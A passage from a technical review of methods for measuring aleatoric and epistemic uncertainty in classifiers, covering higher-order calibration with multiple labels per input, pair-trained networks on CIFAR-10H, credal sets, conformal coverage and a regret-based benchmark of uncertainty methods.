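| Average and variance | 0.5 and 0.16 | 0.5 and 0.16 |
| Two labels, both 1 | 41% | 41% |
| Three labels, all 1 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Four labels, all 1 | 32.8% | 34.3% |
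| Average entropy of the true probabilities | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |

Two labels per input can't distinguish these groups. Three can't either, because the true probabilities in both groups lie symmetrically around 0.5, but four can. The groups have the same aleatoric uncertainty when it is measured by variance, but not when it is measured by entropy. So two labels per input determine the variance decomposition exactly, but the more common entropy decomposition needs more.

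Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. For each group of inputs, a higher-order calibrated model correctly predicts the distribution of true probabilities, such as "half at 0.9 and half at 0.1". The aleatoric term of the entropy decomposition then equals the average true entropy in the group, and the epistemic term equals the average regret under log loss.

No finite number of labels per input can check this fully, so they define a series of weaker conditions. A $k$-snapshot is a set of $k$ independent labels for one input, and a model is $k$-th-order calibrated if it predicts the correct distribution of $k$-snapshots in each group. For $k = 1$ this is ordinary calibration, and for $k = 2$ it is second-order calibration. If a model is $k$-th-order calibrated with error $\epsilon$, its distance from higher-order calibration is at most

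$$\epsilon + \frac{\text{number of classes}}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

The distance adds up the errors over all classes and can be at most 2. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ comes from the same source as the sampling error of vote shares, since a $k$-snapshot is a vote with $k$ voters. The second term is 0.1 for two classes with 100 labels per input, but 0.71 for ten classes with 50 labels, roughly what CIFAR-10H offers. That is an upper limit, so the real distance may be much smaller.

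Two labels per input are enough to estimate Brier entropy, which for two classes is $4p(1-p)$ and is always within 0.15 of ordinary entropy. The guarantee that Ahdritz and colleagues give for ordinary entropy requires about 2.6 times as many labels per input each time the permitted error halves, and far more accurate predictions of the snapshots. They recommend Brier entropy for most practical uses, which seems sensible because few datasets have even ten labels per input.

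More labels also narrow the confidence interval. With exact values for the first $k$ moments, where $k$ is even, the 95% interval for the worked example is $0.5 \pm 0.4 \times 20^{1/k}$. The half-width falls from 1.79 with two labels to 0.54 with ten and 0.46 with twenty, close to the true distance of 0.4.

One can make a $k$-th-order calibrated model from an ordinary trained network by first sorting inputs into groups by the network's predictions. One then samples inputs from each group, collects $k$ labels for each sampled input, and calculates its vote shares. The list of these vote shares becomes the prediction for every input in the group. Ahdritz and colleagues' formula gives the number of sampled inputs that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. With two labels per input, it is about 1,000 per group for two classes and 8,200 for ten. With ten labels per input and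 ten classes, it is about 12.8 million per group, because ten votes can fall on ten classes in 92,378 ways. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the guarantee requires many more of them as the number of labels per input grows.

### How many pairs it takes to measure and correct the variance

Real networks output decimals, so two inputs rarely get exactly the same average and variance. A group of inputs with identical outputs may then contain only one input, which leaves nothing to average over. Sorting similar outputs into buckets solves this, but the answer then depends on how the buckets are chosen.

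Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, 2026) instead add a little random noise to the model's two outputs. The noise blends inputs with similar outputs, so the true average and variance of $p$ change smoothly as the outputs change. The method then fits one smooth curve to the first label to estimate the average of $p$ at each pair of outputs, and another to the product of the two labels to estimate the average of $p^2$.

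Second-order calibration error measures how far the model's implied averages of $p$ and $p^2$ are from the true ones. A model that gives every input in the worked example a prediction of 0.5 and a variance of 0 gets the average of $p$ right, but it implies an average $p^2$ of 0.25 when the true average is 0.41, so its calibration error is 0.16.

With $n$ pairs, the error in measuring this quantity shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ciosek and colleagues also prove that no method can beat $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pairs, as it does for ordinary calibration. The result applies only to the model with the noise added, so people would have to use that noisy model. A fixed set of buckets also gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

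The fitted curves can also correct the model, by replacing its average and variance with the estimated ones. Ciosek and colleagues call this second-order Platt scaling, after a standard method for correcting predicted probabilities. In a simulation, they deliberately undertrained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so that the networks' disagreement was a very poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, with a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

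A second simulation shows why the size of the variance matters as well as the ranking. A clinic can refer borderline patients to specialists at a cost, and a referral is worthwhile only if the patient's condition is clear to a specialist. Patients who would benefit and those who wouldn't both have predicted probabilities near 0.5, so a rule based on the probability alone refers almost nobody. The uncorrected variance ranks the patients correctly but is too small, so a rule with a slightly stricter threshold excludes every patient who would have benefited. The corrected variance gives close to the best possible result.

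Ciosek and colleagues also used real votes from a dataset of 300 weather-related texts with 20 votes each. The task was to find texts on which two new workers would disagree. Checking the top 5% ranked by the corrected scores turned up 46.4 disagreements per 100 texts, compared with 30.9 when only the average was corrected and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. The researchers constructed the two scores themselves, rather than taking them from a real model, so that neither alone could separate ambiguous texts from clear ones. The test therefore shows that the correction works when the scores contain the right information, which a real network's scores may not.

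### When the two labels are not independent

The derivation multiplies the two labels' probabilities, which is valid only if the labels are independent given the input. If every scan is a true 50/50 case but the second doctor copies the first doctor's answer half the time, the chance of two 1s rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the covariance rises from 0 to 0.125. Half of the uncertainty then looks epistemic, even though the model's prediction is perfect.

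Taking both labels from the same person has a similar effect. If 70% of people always read a slight frown as anger and the rest never do, two labels from one person always agree. The covariance is then 0.21, equal to the total uncertainty, and a truly ambiguous face looks like one that the model hasn't learned. Labels from two people chosen at random have a covariance of zero. Real annotation can depart from random choice in less obvious ways. In CIFAR-10N, for example, some batches of pictures seem to have had many more careless workers than others.

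Annotators may also share information that the model lacks. Suppose both doctors see the full-size scan, but the network receives only a small copy in which the fracture is invisible. The doctors agree, so the pairs look like those of the mixed group and the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Johnson and colleagues regard this as a strength. In their account, the input $x$ is whatever information makes the two labels independent, whether or not the network receives all of it. What counts as epistemic therefore depends on what the annotators are shown. This fits the distance meaning of "epistemic" better than the reducibility meaning, because more small copies would not help the network.

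### An average over a group

Second-order calibration is a property of groups of inputs, so the model's prediction can be far from the true probability for a single input. Suppose that 99 of 100 scans with the same output are true 50/50 cases and one is a clear fracture. A calibrated model predicts 0.505 with a variance of about 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05. This prediction is off by only 0.005 for the 99 ambiguous scans but by 0.495 for the clear fracture, and the output is the same for all 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.73, which excludes the clear fracture's true probability of 1. The guarantee allows such a miss for one input in twenty.

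A calibrated variance can still be uninformative. If half of all scans have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a model that outputs a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 for every scan is second-order calibrated. The variance correctly measures the model's uncertainty about the true probability, but because it is the same for every scan, it can't help a doctor choose which scans to check first.

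The interval for badly calibrated models is even weaker because it averages over all inputs, not just those with the same output, so it may be too narrow for one part of the population and too wide for another. All of these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Johnson and colleagues note that their variance estimates were overconfident outside the range of the training data, and suggest combining pairs with a method that detects unfamiliar inputs.

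### Outcomes that happen only once

Two doctors can read the same scan, but Ahdritz and colleagues point out that each patient has only one health outcome, and that no method could get around this. If a model gives a 50% chance of recovery to a group of patients it can't tell apart, the records look the same whether each patient had an even chance or half were certain to recover and the other half certain not to.

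Asking two doctors to predict the recovery doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces the outcome with their opinions. If both doctors confidently make the same mistake, the pairs show little ambiguity, and the method measures how far the model's predictions are from the doctors'. For outcomes that happen only once, any split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on assumptions about how similar patients are, and single outcomes can't confirm those assumptions. Pairs are easiest to get when the labels come from a machine. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can draw as many answers from the large one as the budget allows.

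## Does the reported uncertainty match the distance to the annotators' distribution?

A model's uncertainty scores can rank images perfectly even if every score is ten times too small. A stricter test compares the reported uncertainty with the distance between the model's prediction and the annotators' distribution. If a network gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and reports a variance of 0.01, its prediction should typically lie about 0.1 from the share of annotators who say "cat". Johnson and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10H in 2024, with networks trained on pairs of labels.

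### A network that predicts two votes at once

CIFAR-10H has only 10,000 pictures, so they first trained the network on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10N, drawing two of each picture's three labels at random each time the picture was used. They then continued training on half of CIFAR-10H, again drawing two labels at random each time, and kept the other 5,000 pictures for the test.

The network's last layer produces a 10-by-10 table with a probability for each ordered pair of labels. The order of the two annotators is arbitrary, so the network adds the table to its mirror image, which gives (cat, dog) and (dog, cat) the same probability. The "cat" row sums to the ordinary prediction for "cat". The theorem behind pair training gives the variance as the (cat, cat) cell minus the square of that sum. If the row sums to 0.6 and the cell is 0.40, the variance is $0.40 - 0.36 = 0.04$.

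With so little data, the networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances. To discourage this, the researchers penalized negative eigenvalues in the table. A calibrated table has no negative eigenvalues, and a table without them can't give a negative variance.

They compared two pair-trained networks, one ordinary and one SNGP, with five existing approaches:

- a plain network that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic, so that its variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$
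- an ensemble of eight networks
- an ordinary SNGP
- an evidential network
- Epinet, which feeds random numbers into a small add-on network to get varying predictions

These learned from the same pairs of votes, but as separate examples. The settings for all methods were tuned for accurate predictions, not accurate variances.

### How large the gap was

The target is the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the ten classes. If a network is certain of "cat" but 16% of people say "dog", the squared distance is $0.16^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.051$. Johnson and colleagues estimated this distance from pairs of votes for the same picture, which keeps sampling error in the vote shares from inflating the estimate.

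Their main measure of whether the reported variances match these distances is ECE-2 (second-order expected calibration error). The 5,000 test pictures and ten classes give 50,000 picture-class pairs. They sort these pairs by reported variance, divide them into 100 bins of 500, and take the difference between the average reported variance and the average squared error in each bin. ECE-2 is the average size of these differences, multiplied by ten to give a total per picture. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

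| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | ECE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The ensemble's real squared error is almost four times its reported value, while the pair-trained SNGP's reported value is almost exactly right. The ordinary pair-trained network's reported value is still about a quarter too low. For the five existing approaches, ECE-2 nearly equals the difference between the first two columns, which can happen only if a method errs in the same direction in almost every bin. The plain network therefore overestimates its error in nearly every bin, and the other four underestimate theirs.

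On these pictures, the plain network's reported variance is a little more than twice its squared error because the variance includes the annotators' disagreement. With ten classes, the evidential network's formula can't give any class a variance above about 0.02, although the squared error of a confident mistake is close to 1. The evidential network also spreads its predictions over classes that no annotator chose, which explains much of its large error.

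Pair training added a good estimate of how wrong the predictions were, but it did not make the predictions noticeably better. The two SNGP versions had the same accuracy, 94.9%, and almost the same KL divergence from the vote shares.

### Made-up classes and scrambled pictures

Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder in two ways. They split each class into three made-up subclasses, such as dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3, and drew the subclass at random in fixed proportions. The random draw adds ambiguity that no network can remove. They also rearranged the pixels in the middle of every picture in the same way. The rearrangement loses no information, so the true label probabilities stay the same and any increase in error is epistemic.

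With both changes, the ensemble's reported variance was still 0.014, although its squared error had risen to 0.148. The pair-trained SNGP's reported variance was 0.153, close to its squared error of 0.150.

The ensemble's unchanged figure is partly a coincidence, as the separate results for the two changes show (these come from single training runs):

| Version of the task | Ensemble: reported | Ensemble: actual | Pair-trained SNGP: reported | Pair-trained SNGP: actual |
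|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Extra classes | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Scrambled | 0.028 | 0.289 | 0.280 | 0.286 |
| Both | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Splitting a class into three random parts roughly halves all squared distances, because an error of 0.3 on "dog" becomes three smaller errors whose squares add up to less. Scrambling doubled the ensemble's reported variance, and splitting then halved it. The ensemble did react to the scrambling, but its variance only doubled while its error grew more than fivefold.

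No single factor would correct the ensemble's variance. Multiplying it by about four would make it right on average for the original pictures, but the scrambled ones need a factor of ten. Someone with no repeated labels wouldn't know which factor to use.

### What an average over bins leaves open

ECE-2 compares averages over groups, so it has the same limit as second-order calibration itself. A bin of 500 predictions with a reported variance of 0.1 passes if every prediction is off by 0.32, and also if 450 are perfect and 50 are completely wrong.

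Many of the 100 bins are also easy. Most of the ten classes are implausible for any given picture, and for those classes the reported variance and the squared error are both close to zero.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that pair training gets the average size of the gap right, even after a change that makes the network much worse. It doesn't show that the network recognises each picture it has not learned.

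### From two votes to fifty

Ahdritz and colleagues tested larger numbers of votes later in 2024. They trained an ordinary network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with one label each, then corrected its predictions with their grouping method, which replaces each prediction with the list of vote shares in its group. They used $k$ votes for each picture in one half of CIFAR-10H and formed 100 groups by predicted class and the probability of that class, in steps of ten percentage points.

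They tested on the other half of the pictures, comparing the average entropy in a group's list with the average entropy of the full vote shares of about 50 annotators. On FER+, they also compared this correction with a network that learns to predict $k$ votes directly, as Johnson and colleagues' network does with two votes. The table gives the average error in the aleatoric estimate.

| Votes per picture | CIFAR-10H, corrected afterwards | FER+, corrected afterwards | FER+, learned directly |
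|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | – | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | – |
| 50 | 0.026 | – | – |

An eight-network ensemble and Epinet had errors of 0.308 and 0.307 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as the correction with two votes.

The steady improvement is less impressive than it looks, because entropies computed from few votes are biased downward, and this bias shrinks as the number of votes grows, however good the network is. With fifty votes, the method compares the average entropies of the two halves of each group, which would be close even if the pictures had been grouped at random. The small error confirms that the correction works as the theory predicts, but we can learn little from it about how well the groups separate ambiguous pictures from clear ones. The error with two votes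 would also have been much smaller with Brier entropy, which can be estimated from two votes without bias.

The size of the errors is also a little puzzling. A single vote has zero entropy, so the error with one vote should equal the average entropy of the annotators' votes, which is 0.17 on CIFAR-10H. The reported error is 0.501, about three times as high. Perhaps small groups with many ambiguous pictures counted as much as large groups of clear ones.

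The example pictures are more informative about the split itself. Those with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual, such as close crops or objects at odd angles, but people found them relatively easy to identify. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators disagreed about. A few of these looked clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms, but annotators had still disagreed about them. These are selected examples, and the correction gives every picture in a group the same split, so it can't pick out one unlearned picture within a group.

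The FER+ results are a partial check on learning from pairs. Training directly on two votes reduced the error from 0.615 to 0.418, but correcting an ordinary network with two votes per face reduced it more. Adding a third and fourth vote to the direct training helped only slightly. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that the two methods sort the faces into different groups, so their errors aren't exactly comparable.

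### Reporting a set of distributions

A model can report a credal set instead of a variance. A credal set contains all the label distributions that remain plausible for an input. Most of the methods below give a range for each class, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 to 0.4 for "dog". A wider range means more epistemic uncertainty. A narrow range around 0.5 means the picture itself is ambiguous.

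Two numbers describe how good such sets are. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true label distribution, in practice the annotator distribution, lies inside the set. Efficiency measures how small the sets are. For $K$ classes with lower and upper limits $\underline p_k$ and $\overline p_k$, it is the average over all inputs of

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\overline p_k - \underline p_k\big).$$

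Suppose that 65%, 70%, 75% and 100% of annotators call four photos a cat, and that a model gives all four the range 0.6 to 0.8. The range contains three of the four annotator shares, so the model's coverage is 75%. Both classes have a range of width 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.8. If the model widens the range to 0.6 to 1, its coverage rises to 100% and its efficiency falls to 0.6.

Neither coverage nor efficiency means much alone, because a model that allows every distribution always has full coverage with an efficiency of zero, and a model that reports a single distribution has an efficiency of 1 but almost never matches the annotators' shares exactly. One method is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

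Efficiency also depends on the number of classes. A model that cannot tell at all whether a picture shows a cat or a dog has an efficiency of zero if these are the only classes. If there are eight others, as in CIFAR-10, and the model rules them all out, its efficiency is 0.8. A model can therefore have high efficiency on CIFAR-10 and still be unable to choose between the classes it has not ruled out.

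### Keeping every model that fits almost as well

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) constructs the credal set from all models that fit the training labels nearly as well as the best one. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the training labels divided by the probability the best model gives them. A model is included if this ratio is at least $\alpha$.

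They illustrate the idea with ten flips of a fair coin, which can stand for ten people labelling a photo that truly divides people 50/50. If six of them say "cat", the best estimate is 0.6, and the relative likelihood of another probability $p$ is

$$\gamma(p) = \left(\frac{p}{0.6}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{1-p}{0.4}\right)^{4}.$$

With 6 "cat" labels out of 10, the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, and the set contains every value whose relative likelihood is at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the set runs from 0.53 to 0.67 and misses the true value. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it runs from 0.49 to 0.70 and contains the true value, but the efficiency falls from 0.86 to 0.80. With 600 "cat" labels out of 1,000, the set for $\alpha = 0.8$ would run only from 0.59 to 0.61, so its width does reflect the amount of evidence.

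Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset almost as well as the best one. Löhr and colleagues approximate them with 20 networks and stop training each one at a different relative likelihood between $\alpha$ and 1. Ordinary ensemble members tend to be too similar, so each network here starts almost certain of one class, with the classes taken in turn. The set therefore includes every possible distribution at the start and shrinks as the networks learn.

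They tested coverage and efficiency on three datasets against four other ways of building credal sets:

- On CIFAR-10, with the CIFAR-10H votes as the truth, their sets combined high coverage with high efficiency. The ranges of an ordinary ensemble came close.
- On ChaosNLI, they could reach a wide span of coverage levels by changing $\alpha$. A rival method that discards the ensemble members furthest from the rest could reach only low coverage.
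- On QualityMRI, 310 medical scans whose image quality radiologists had rated, their sets reached only the upper half of the coverage scale.

The width of these sets depends on design choices as well as evidence. When the researchers strengthened the initial bias towards one class, coverage on ChaosNLI generally rose. With a very strong bias, some networks probably never finished learning, which widened the sets for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

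The sets with high coverage were also worse at recognising unfamiliar pictures. With $\alpha = 1$, a picture of a house number got a higher epistemic score than an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture 95% of the time. This fell to 74% with $\alpha = 0.4$ and to 58% with $\alpha = 0.2$, not much better than chance. Lowering $\alpha$ widens the sets for familiar pictures too, so a wide set is no longer a good sign that a picture is unfamiliar. A user who wants sets that contain the annotators' distribution may need a different setting from one who wants to find unlearned inputs.

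### Sets from a single network

Training 20 networks takes a lot of compute and is infeasible for the largest models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) use only one network in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*. They add the same constant to the network's raw score for one class on every training picture. They increase the constant until the training labels are less likely by the factor $\alpha$, which gives the upper limit for that class, and then decrease it in the same way to find the lower limit.

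On CIFAR-10, these sets were better than those of the 20 networks at high target coverage and about as good at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, the method could reach almost any level of coverage. It also worked without retraining on CLIP, a large model that links pictures and text.

For telling ambiguous pictures from unlearned ones, though, the method has a serious limitation. The constants are the same for every new picture. Adding $t$ to a class's raw score changes its probability from $p$ to

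$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1-p+p\,e^{t}},$$

which depends on nothing about the picture except $p$. If the constants are 1 and −1, every prediction of 0.5 gets the range 0.27 to 0.73. The blurred photo and the hairless cat, both with a prediction of 50/50, therefore get identical sets. A picture with a prediction of 99% "dog" gets the range 0.97 to 0.996, even if it shows a hairless cat.

Hofman and colleagues show two CIFAR-10H pictures that the method appears to separate. One is a ship in a dry dock, with wide ranges for ship, truck and car. The other is an animal in an odd pose that divides annotators between cat and dog. Any difference between the sets for these pictures comes from CLIP's ordinary predictions. The good results on CIFAR-10 therefore show a weakness in the test, because a method can do well on coverage and efficiency without any information that distinguishes ambiguous inputs from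 unlearned ones.

### Sets that grow where training data are scarce

CreWare, a method from Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, does use more than the prediction. It compares the network's internal representation of a new picture with those of all the training pictures. Each training picture counts as a vote for its own label, with a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The weighted vote shares $\hat p$ are the local estimate, and the sum of the weights, $e(x)$, measures how much evidence there is nearby. The set contains every distribution $p$ with

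$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a local estimate of 50/50, the range for "cat" is correctly narrow, from 0.47 to 0.53, if the blurred photo has evidence equivalent to 1,000 training pictures. If the hairless cat has evidence equivalent to only one, the range is correctly wide, from almost 0 to almost 1.

The method still relies on the network's representation. If the network represents sharp photos of two similar animals almost identically, the nearby training labels will be plentiful and evenly split, so the set will be a narrow range around 0.5. The network's failure then looks like ambiguity. This is the problem with single labels, and a second label per picture would solve it.

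### Guaranteed coverage

None of these three methods guarantees a level of coverage that the user chooses. Conformal prediction can, by checking a model against inputs held out of training. For credal sets, these inputs need annotator distributions. The user measures the distance from each distribution to the model's prediction and takes one of the larger distances as the radius of the set for new inputs. With 99 held-out inputs, taking the 90th smallest distance gives at least 90% coverage for a new input from the same source. Löhr and colleagues left a 2024 method of this kind out of their comparison because it needs label distributions, which their own method does not.

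The coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs. If the radius is the same for every input, coverage can be exactly right even though the sets don't show which inputs the model hasn't learned. To be useful, the sets must also be wider for inputs the model has learned less well.

Javanmardi and colleagues use credal sets to give the user a short list of labels. Ordinary conformal lists contain the right label with, say, 90% probability on average, but the probability may be 99% for clear pictures and 60% for ambiguous ones. If a credal set is sure to contain the true distribution, the 90% can be guaranteed for each picture.

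Suppose the probability of "cat" lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the list should contain a random annotator's answer at least 90% of the time. The list always includes "cat" and includes "dog" with probability $b$. In the worst case "cat" has a probability of 0.6, so

$$0.6 + 0.4\,b \ge 0.9,$$

which gives $b = 0.75$ and an average of 1.75 labels. If the model knew that the probability was exactly 0.7, it would need only 1.67. The difference of 0.08 labels is the price of not knowing. Javanmardi and colleagues find the shortest such list for any number of classes by requiring the chosen coverage at every corner of the credal set.

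Real credal sets sometimes miss the true label distribution. For this case, the paper uses a separate set of inputs with known label distributions to adjust how cautious the lists are. It proves that, with high probability, the coverage for a given input then reaches the chosen level. The guarantee again requires many labels per input, at least for the inputs used in the adjustment, and it treats the vote shares as the true probabilities.

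### Why exact coverage is hard to judge

Sampling error affects coverage more than it affects the average squared error. Suppose that 70% of people would call a picture a cat, and a model reports a range of 0.68 to 0.72 for that share. The range contains the true share, but the share recorded from 50 votes falls inside it only when 34, 35 or 36 people say "cat", which happens 36% of the time. If the model did this well on every picture of this kind, its measured coverage would be 36%. To reach about 91%, it would have to widen the range to 0.6 to 0.8, even though the narrower range already contained the true share.

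Löhr and colleagues count a picture as covered only if the vote share of every class lies within its limits. Nearly every CIFAR-10H picture is clear enough that at least one of the ten classes has no votes, so that class's lower limit must be exactly zero for the picture to count as covered. A neural network's output probabilities are never exactly zero, except through rounding, so the rule taken literally would give almost no coverage on this dataset. Since the reported coverage is high, rounding or some tolerance presumably determines whether many of these pictures count as covered, and a different tolerance could change the result.

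Stray votes have the same effect. If one of 51 annotators clicks "frog" on a sharp photo of a cat, the set has to allow a 2% chance of a frog. A model that correctly rules out frogs fails on this picture, while a vaguer one passes.

The squared error in Johnson and colleagues' experiment avoids most of this because it averages over thousands of pictures, whose sampling errors largely cancel out once the estimate is unbiased. Coverage is a yes-or-no judgement on each picture, and when the sets are small, noise mostly turns a correct "yes" into a "no". A fairer check would test whether any distribution in the set could plausibly have produced the recorded votes. With about 50 votes per picture, this check would be easy to pass, because many distributions could have produced them.

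## Ranking methods by how well they find the model's avoidable error

A doctor who has time to check only a tenth of a model's predictions can work from a list that puts those with the most avoidable error first, without knowing exactly how wrong each one is. In a benchmark revised in November 2026, Paplhám and colleagues used annotator distributions to measure how close existing methods come to producing such a list.

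### Risk, Bayes risk and regret

Write $p$ for the true label probabilities of an input $x$, $q$ for the model's prediction and $\ell$ for the loss. Then

$$\underbrace{T(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\ell(q,y)]}_{\text{risk}}, \qquad \underbrace{A(x) = \min_{r}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\ell(r,y)]}_{\text{Bayes risk}}, \qquad \underbrace{E(x) = T(x) - A(x)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The risk is the model's expected loss. The Bayes risk is the part that would remain for the best possible predictor given $p$, so it is the true aleatoric uncertainty. The regret is the avoidable part, which is the true epistemic uncertainty when that term is defined as a distance. Under log loss, the Bayes risk is the entropy of $p$ and the regret is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$.

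Suppose a model predicts 50% cat and 50% dog for two photos. Annotators split evenly on one, while 98% of them call the other a cat. The log loss of a 50/50 prediction is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats whichever label comes up, so both photos have the same risk:

| Annotators | Risk | Bayes risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 98% cat, 2% dog | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

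A perfect estimate of the risk could not tell these photos apart, but a perfect estimate of the regret would.

The regret depends on the loss. If 90% of people say "cat" and the model gives "cat" 55%, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss. Under 0/1 loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is right, the regret is zero because the model still picks the best class. For guesses of a person's age, Paplhám and colleagues use the absolute error in years. If half of the annotators guess 30 and half guess 40, every answer between 30 and 40 has an expected error of five years, so all of these answers have zero regret.

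### The regret task

In ordinary selective prediction, a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and the best rule is to decline whenever the risk exceeds that penalty. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) replaces the loss with the regret, so the best rule is to decline whenever the expected regret exceeds the fixed penalty $\delta$.

This rule makes sense when the rejected inputs go to someone who knows the true probabilities. If referring an input to a doctor is worthwhile only when it reduces the loss by more than 0.3 nats, the 98/2 case is worth referring because the doctor would reduce the loss by 0.595 nats. The 50/50 case isn't, because the doctor couldn't do better than the model. If nobody answers the rejected inputs and only the loss on the answered ones matters, the older rule is right.

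Franc and Paplham tested the rule on noisy data from random cubic curves. Across 3,000 trials, rejecting by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. Rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well with little data, when most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but fell behind as the training set grew. This was an easy case, because the model was given the noise level and the family of curves.

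To score a method, one sorts the test inputs by its epistemic score, keeps the $k$ inputs with the lowest scores and calculates their average regret. The average of this value over all $k$ is the area under the regret–coverage curve. Paplhám and colleagues then rescale the area so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1:

$$\frac{\text{area}(\text{score}) - \text{area}(\text{perfect})}{\text{area}(\text{random}) - \text{area}(\text{perfect})}.$$

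Suppose photos A, B, C and D have regrets of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. In the perfect order, the average regret of the photos kept is 0, 0, 0.067 and 0.2 as the number kept rises from one to four, which gives an area of 0.067. A random order has an expected average of 0.2 at every step, so its expected area is 0.2. A score that keeps A first, then C, B and D gives averages of 0, 0.1, 0.067 and 0.2, for an area of 0.092. Its normalised area is $(0.092-0.067)/(0.2-0.067) \approx 0.19$. A score that tends to keep the worst predictions first has a normalised area above 1.

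### Which methods find their own errors

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, and those fourteen plus a variant of one on eight DCIC datasets. They did not test Johnson and colleagues' pair-trained networks. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from one label per picture.

The table shows seven of the methods on CIFAR-10H under log loss, with their ranks among all fourteen in brackets. SWAG fits a distribution to network weights saved late in training, then makes several predictions using weights drawn from it. PostNet and NatPN resemble evidential networks but base their confidence on how densely the training data cover the area around the input. The column for unfamiliar pictures gives the chance that a picture from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, gets a higher epistemic score than a CIFAR-10 picture. The active learning column gives the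 average accuracy when each method chose its own training pictures.

| Method | Normalised regret area | Raw area, nats | Accuracy | Unfamiliar pictures | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) | 90.3% | 0.861 (5) | 80.7% (3) |
| SWAG | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) | 90.0% | 0.822 (11) | 79.8% (4) |
| SNGP | 0.370 (3) | 0.122 (2) | 94.6% | 0.816 (12) | 73.1% (10) |
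| DDU | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) | 95.2% | 0.899 (2) | 67.3% (13) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) | 95.9% | 0.902 (1) | 83.1% (1) |
| PostNet | 0.576 (13) | 0.319 (12) | 93.5% | 0.837 (6) | 70.8% (12) |
| NatPN | 1.858 (14) | 0.514 (13) | 94.7% | 0.256 (14) | 72.5% (11) |

The evidential network ranks first by normalised area and last by raw area. It is the best at finding its avoidable error, but it makes so much of this error that the predictions that are kept are still the worst. Its average regret must be above 0.81 nats, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network with dropout.

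Part of the reason may be that underconfidence is easy to detect. If a network assigns probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60% to the right classes of three clear photos, the regrets are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.51 nats, and ranking the photos by the network's confidence puts them in the right order. A network that is 99.9% confident on nearly every clear photo has little regret on most of them. Its remaining regret comes largely from confident mistakes and stray votes, which its confidence doesn't reveal. The three least accurate methods on CIFAR-10H came first, second and fourth on the normalised area, so a good normalised area is not in itself a reason to use a method.

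The same thing happened on APPA-REAL. PostNet had the best normalised area, 0.375, but its age guesses were off by 8.3 years on average, compared with about 5.9 for most other methods. Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 50% seems the more sensible choice because it had the second-best normalised area (0.486), the best raw area and an average error of 5.9 years.

No method did well everywhere. SWAG looks strongest on CIFAR-10H, where it was also first under the Brier loss and fourth under 0/1 loss. On the DCIC datasets, however, it came thirteenth of fifteen when the networks learned from annotator distributions and fourteenth when they learned from majority labels. With annotator distributions, BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, had the best average on DCIC at 0.469, about halfway between perfect and random. With majority labels, the evidential network was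 best on seven of the eight datasets.

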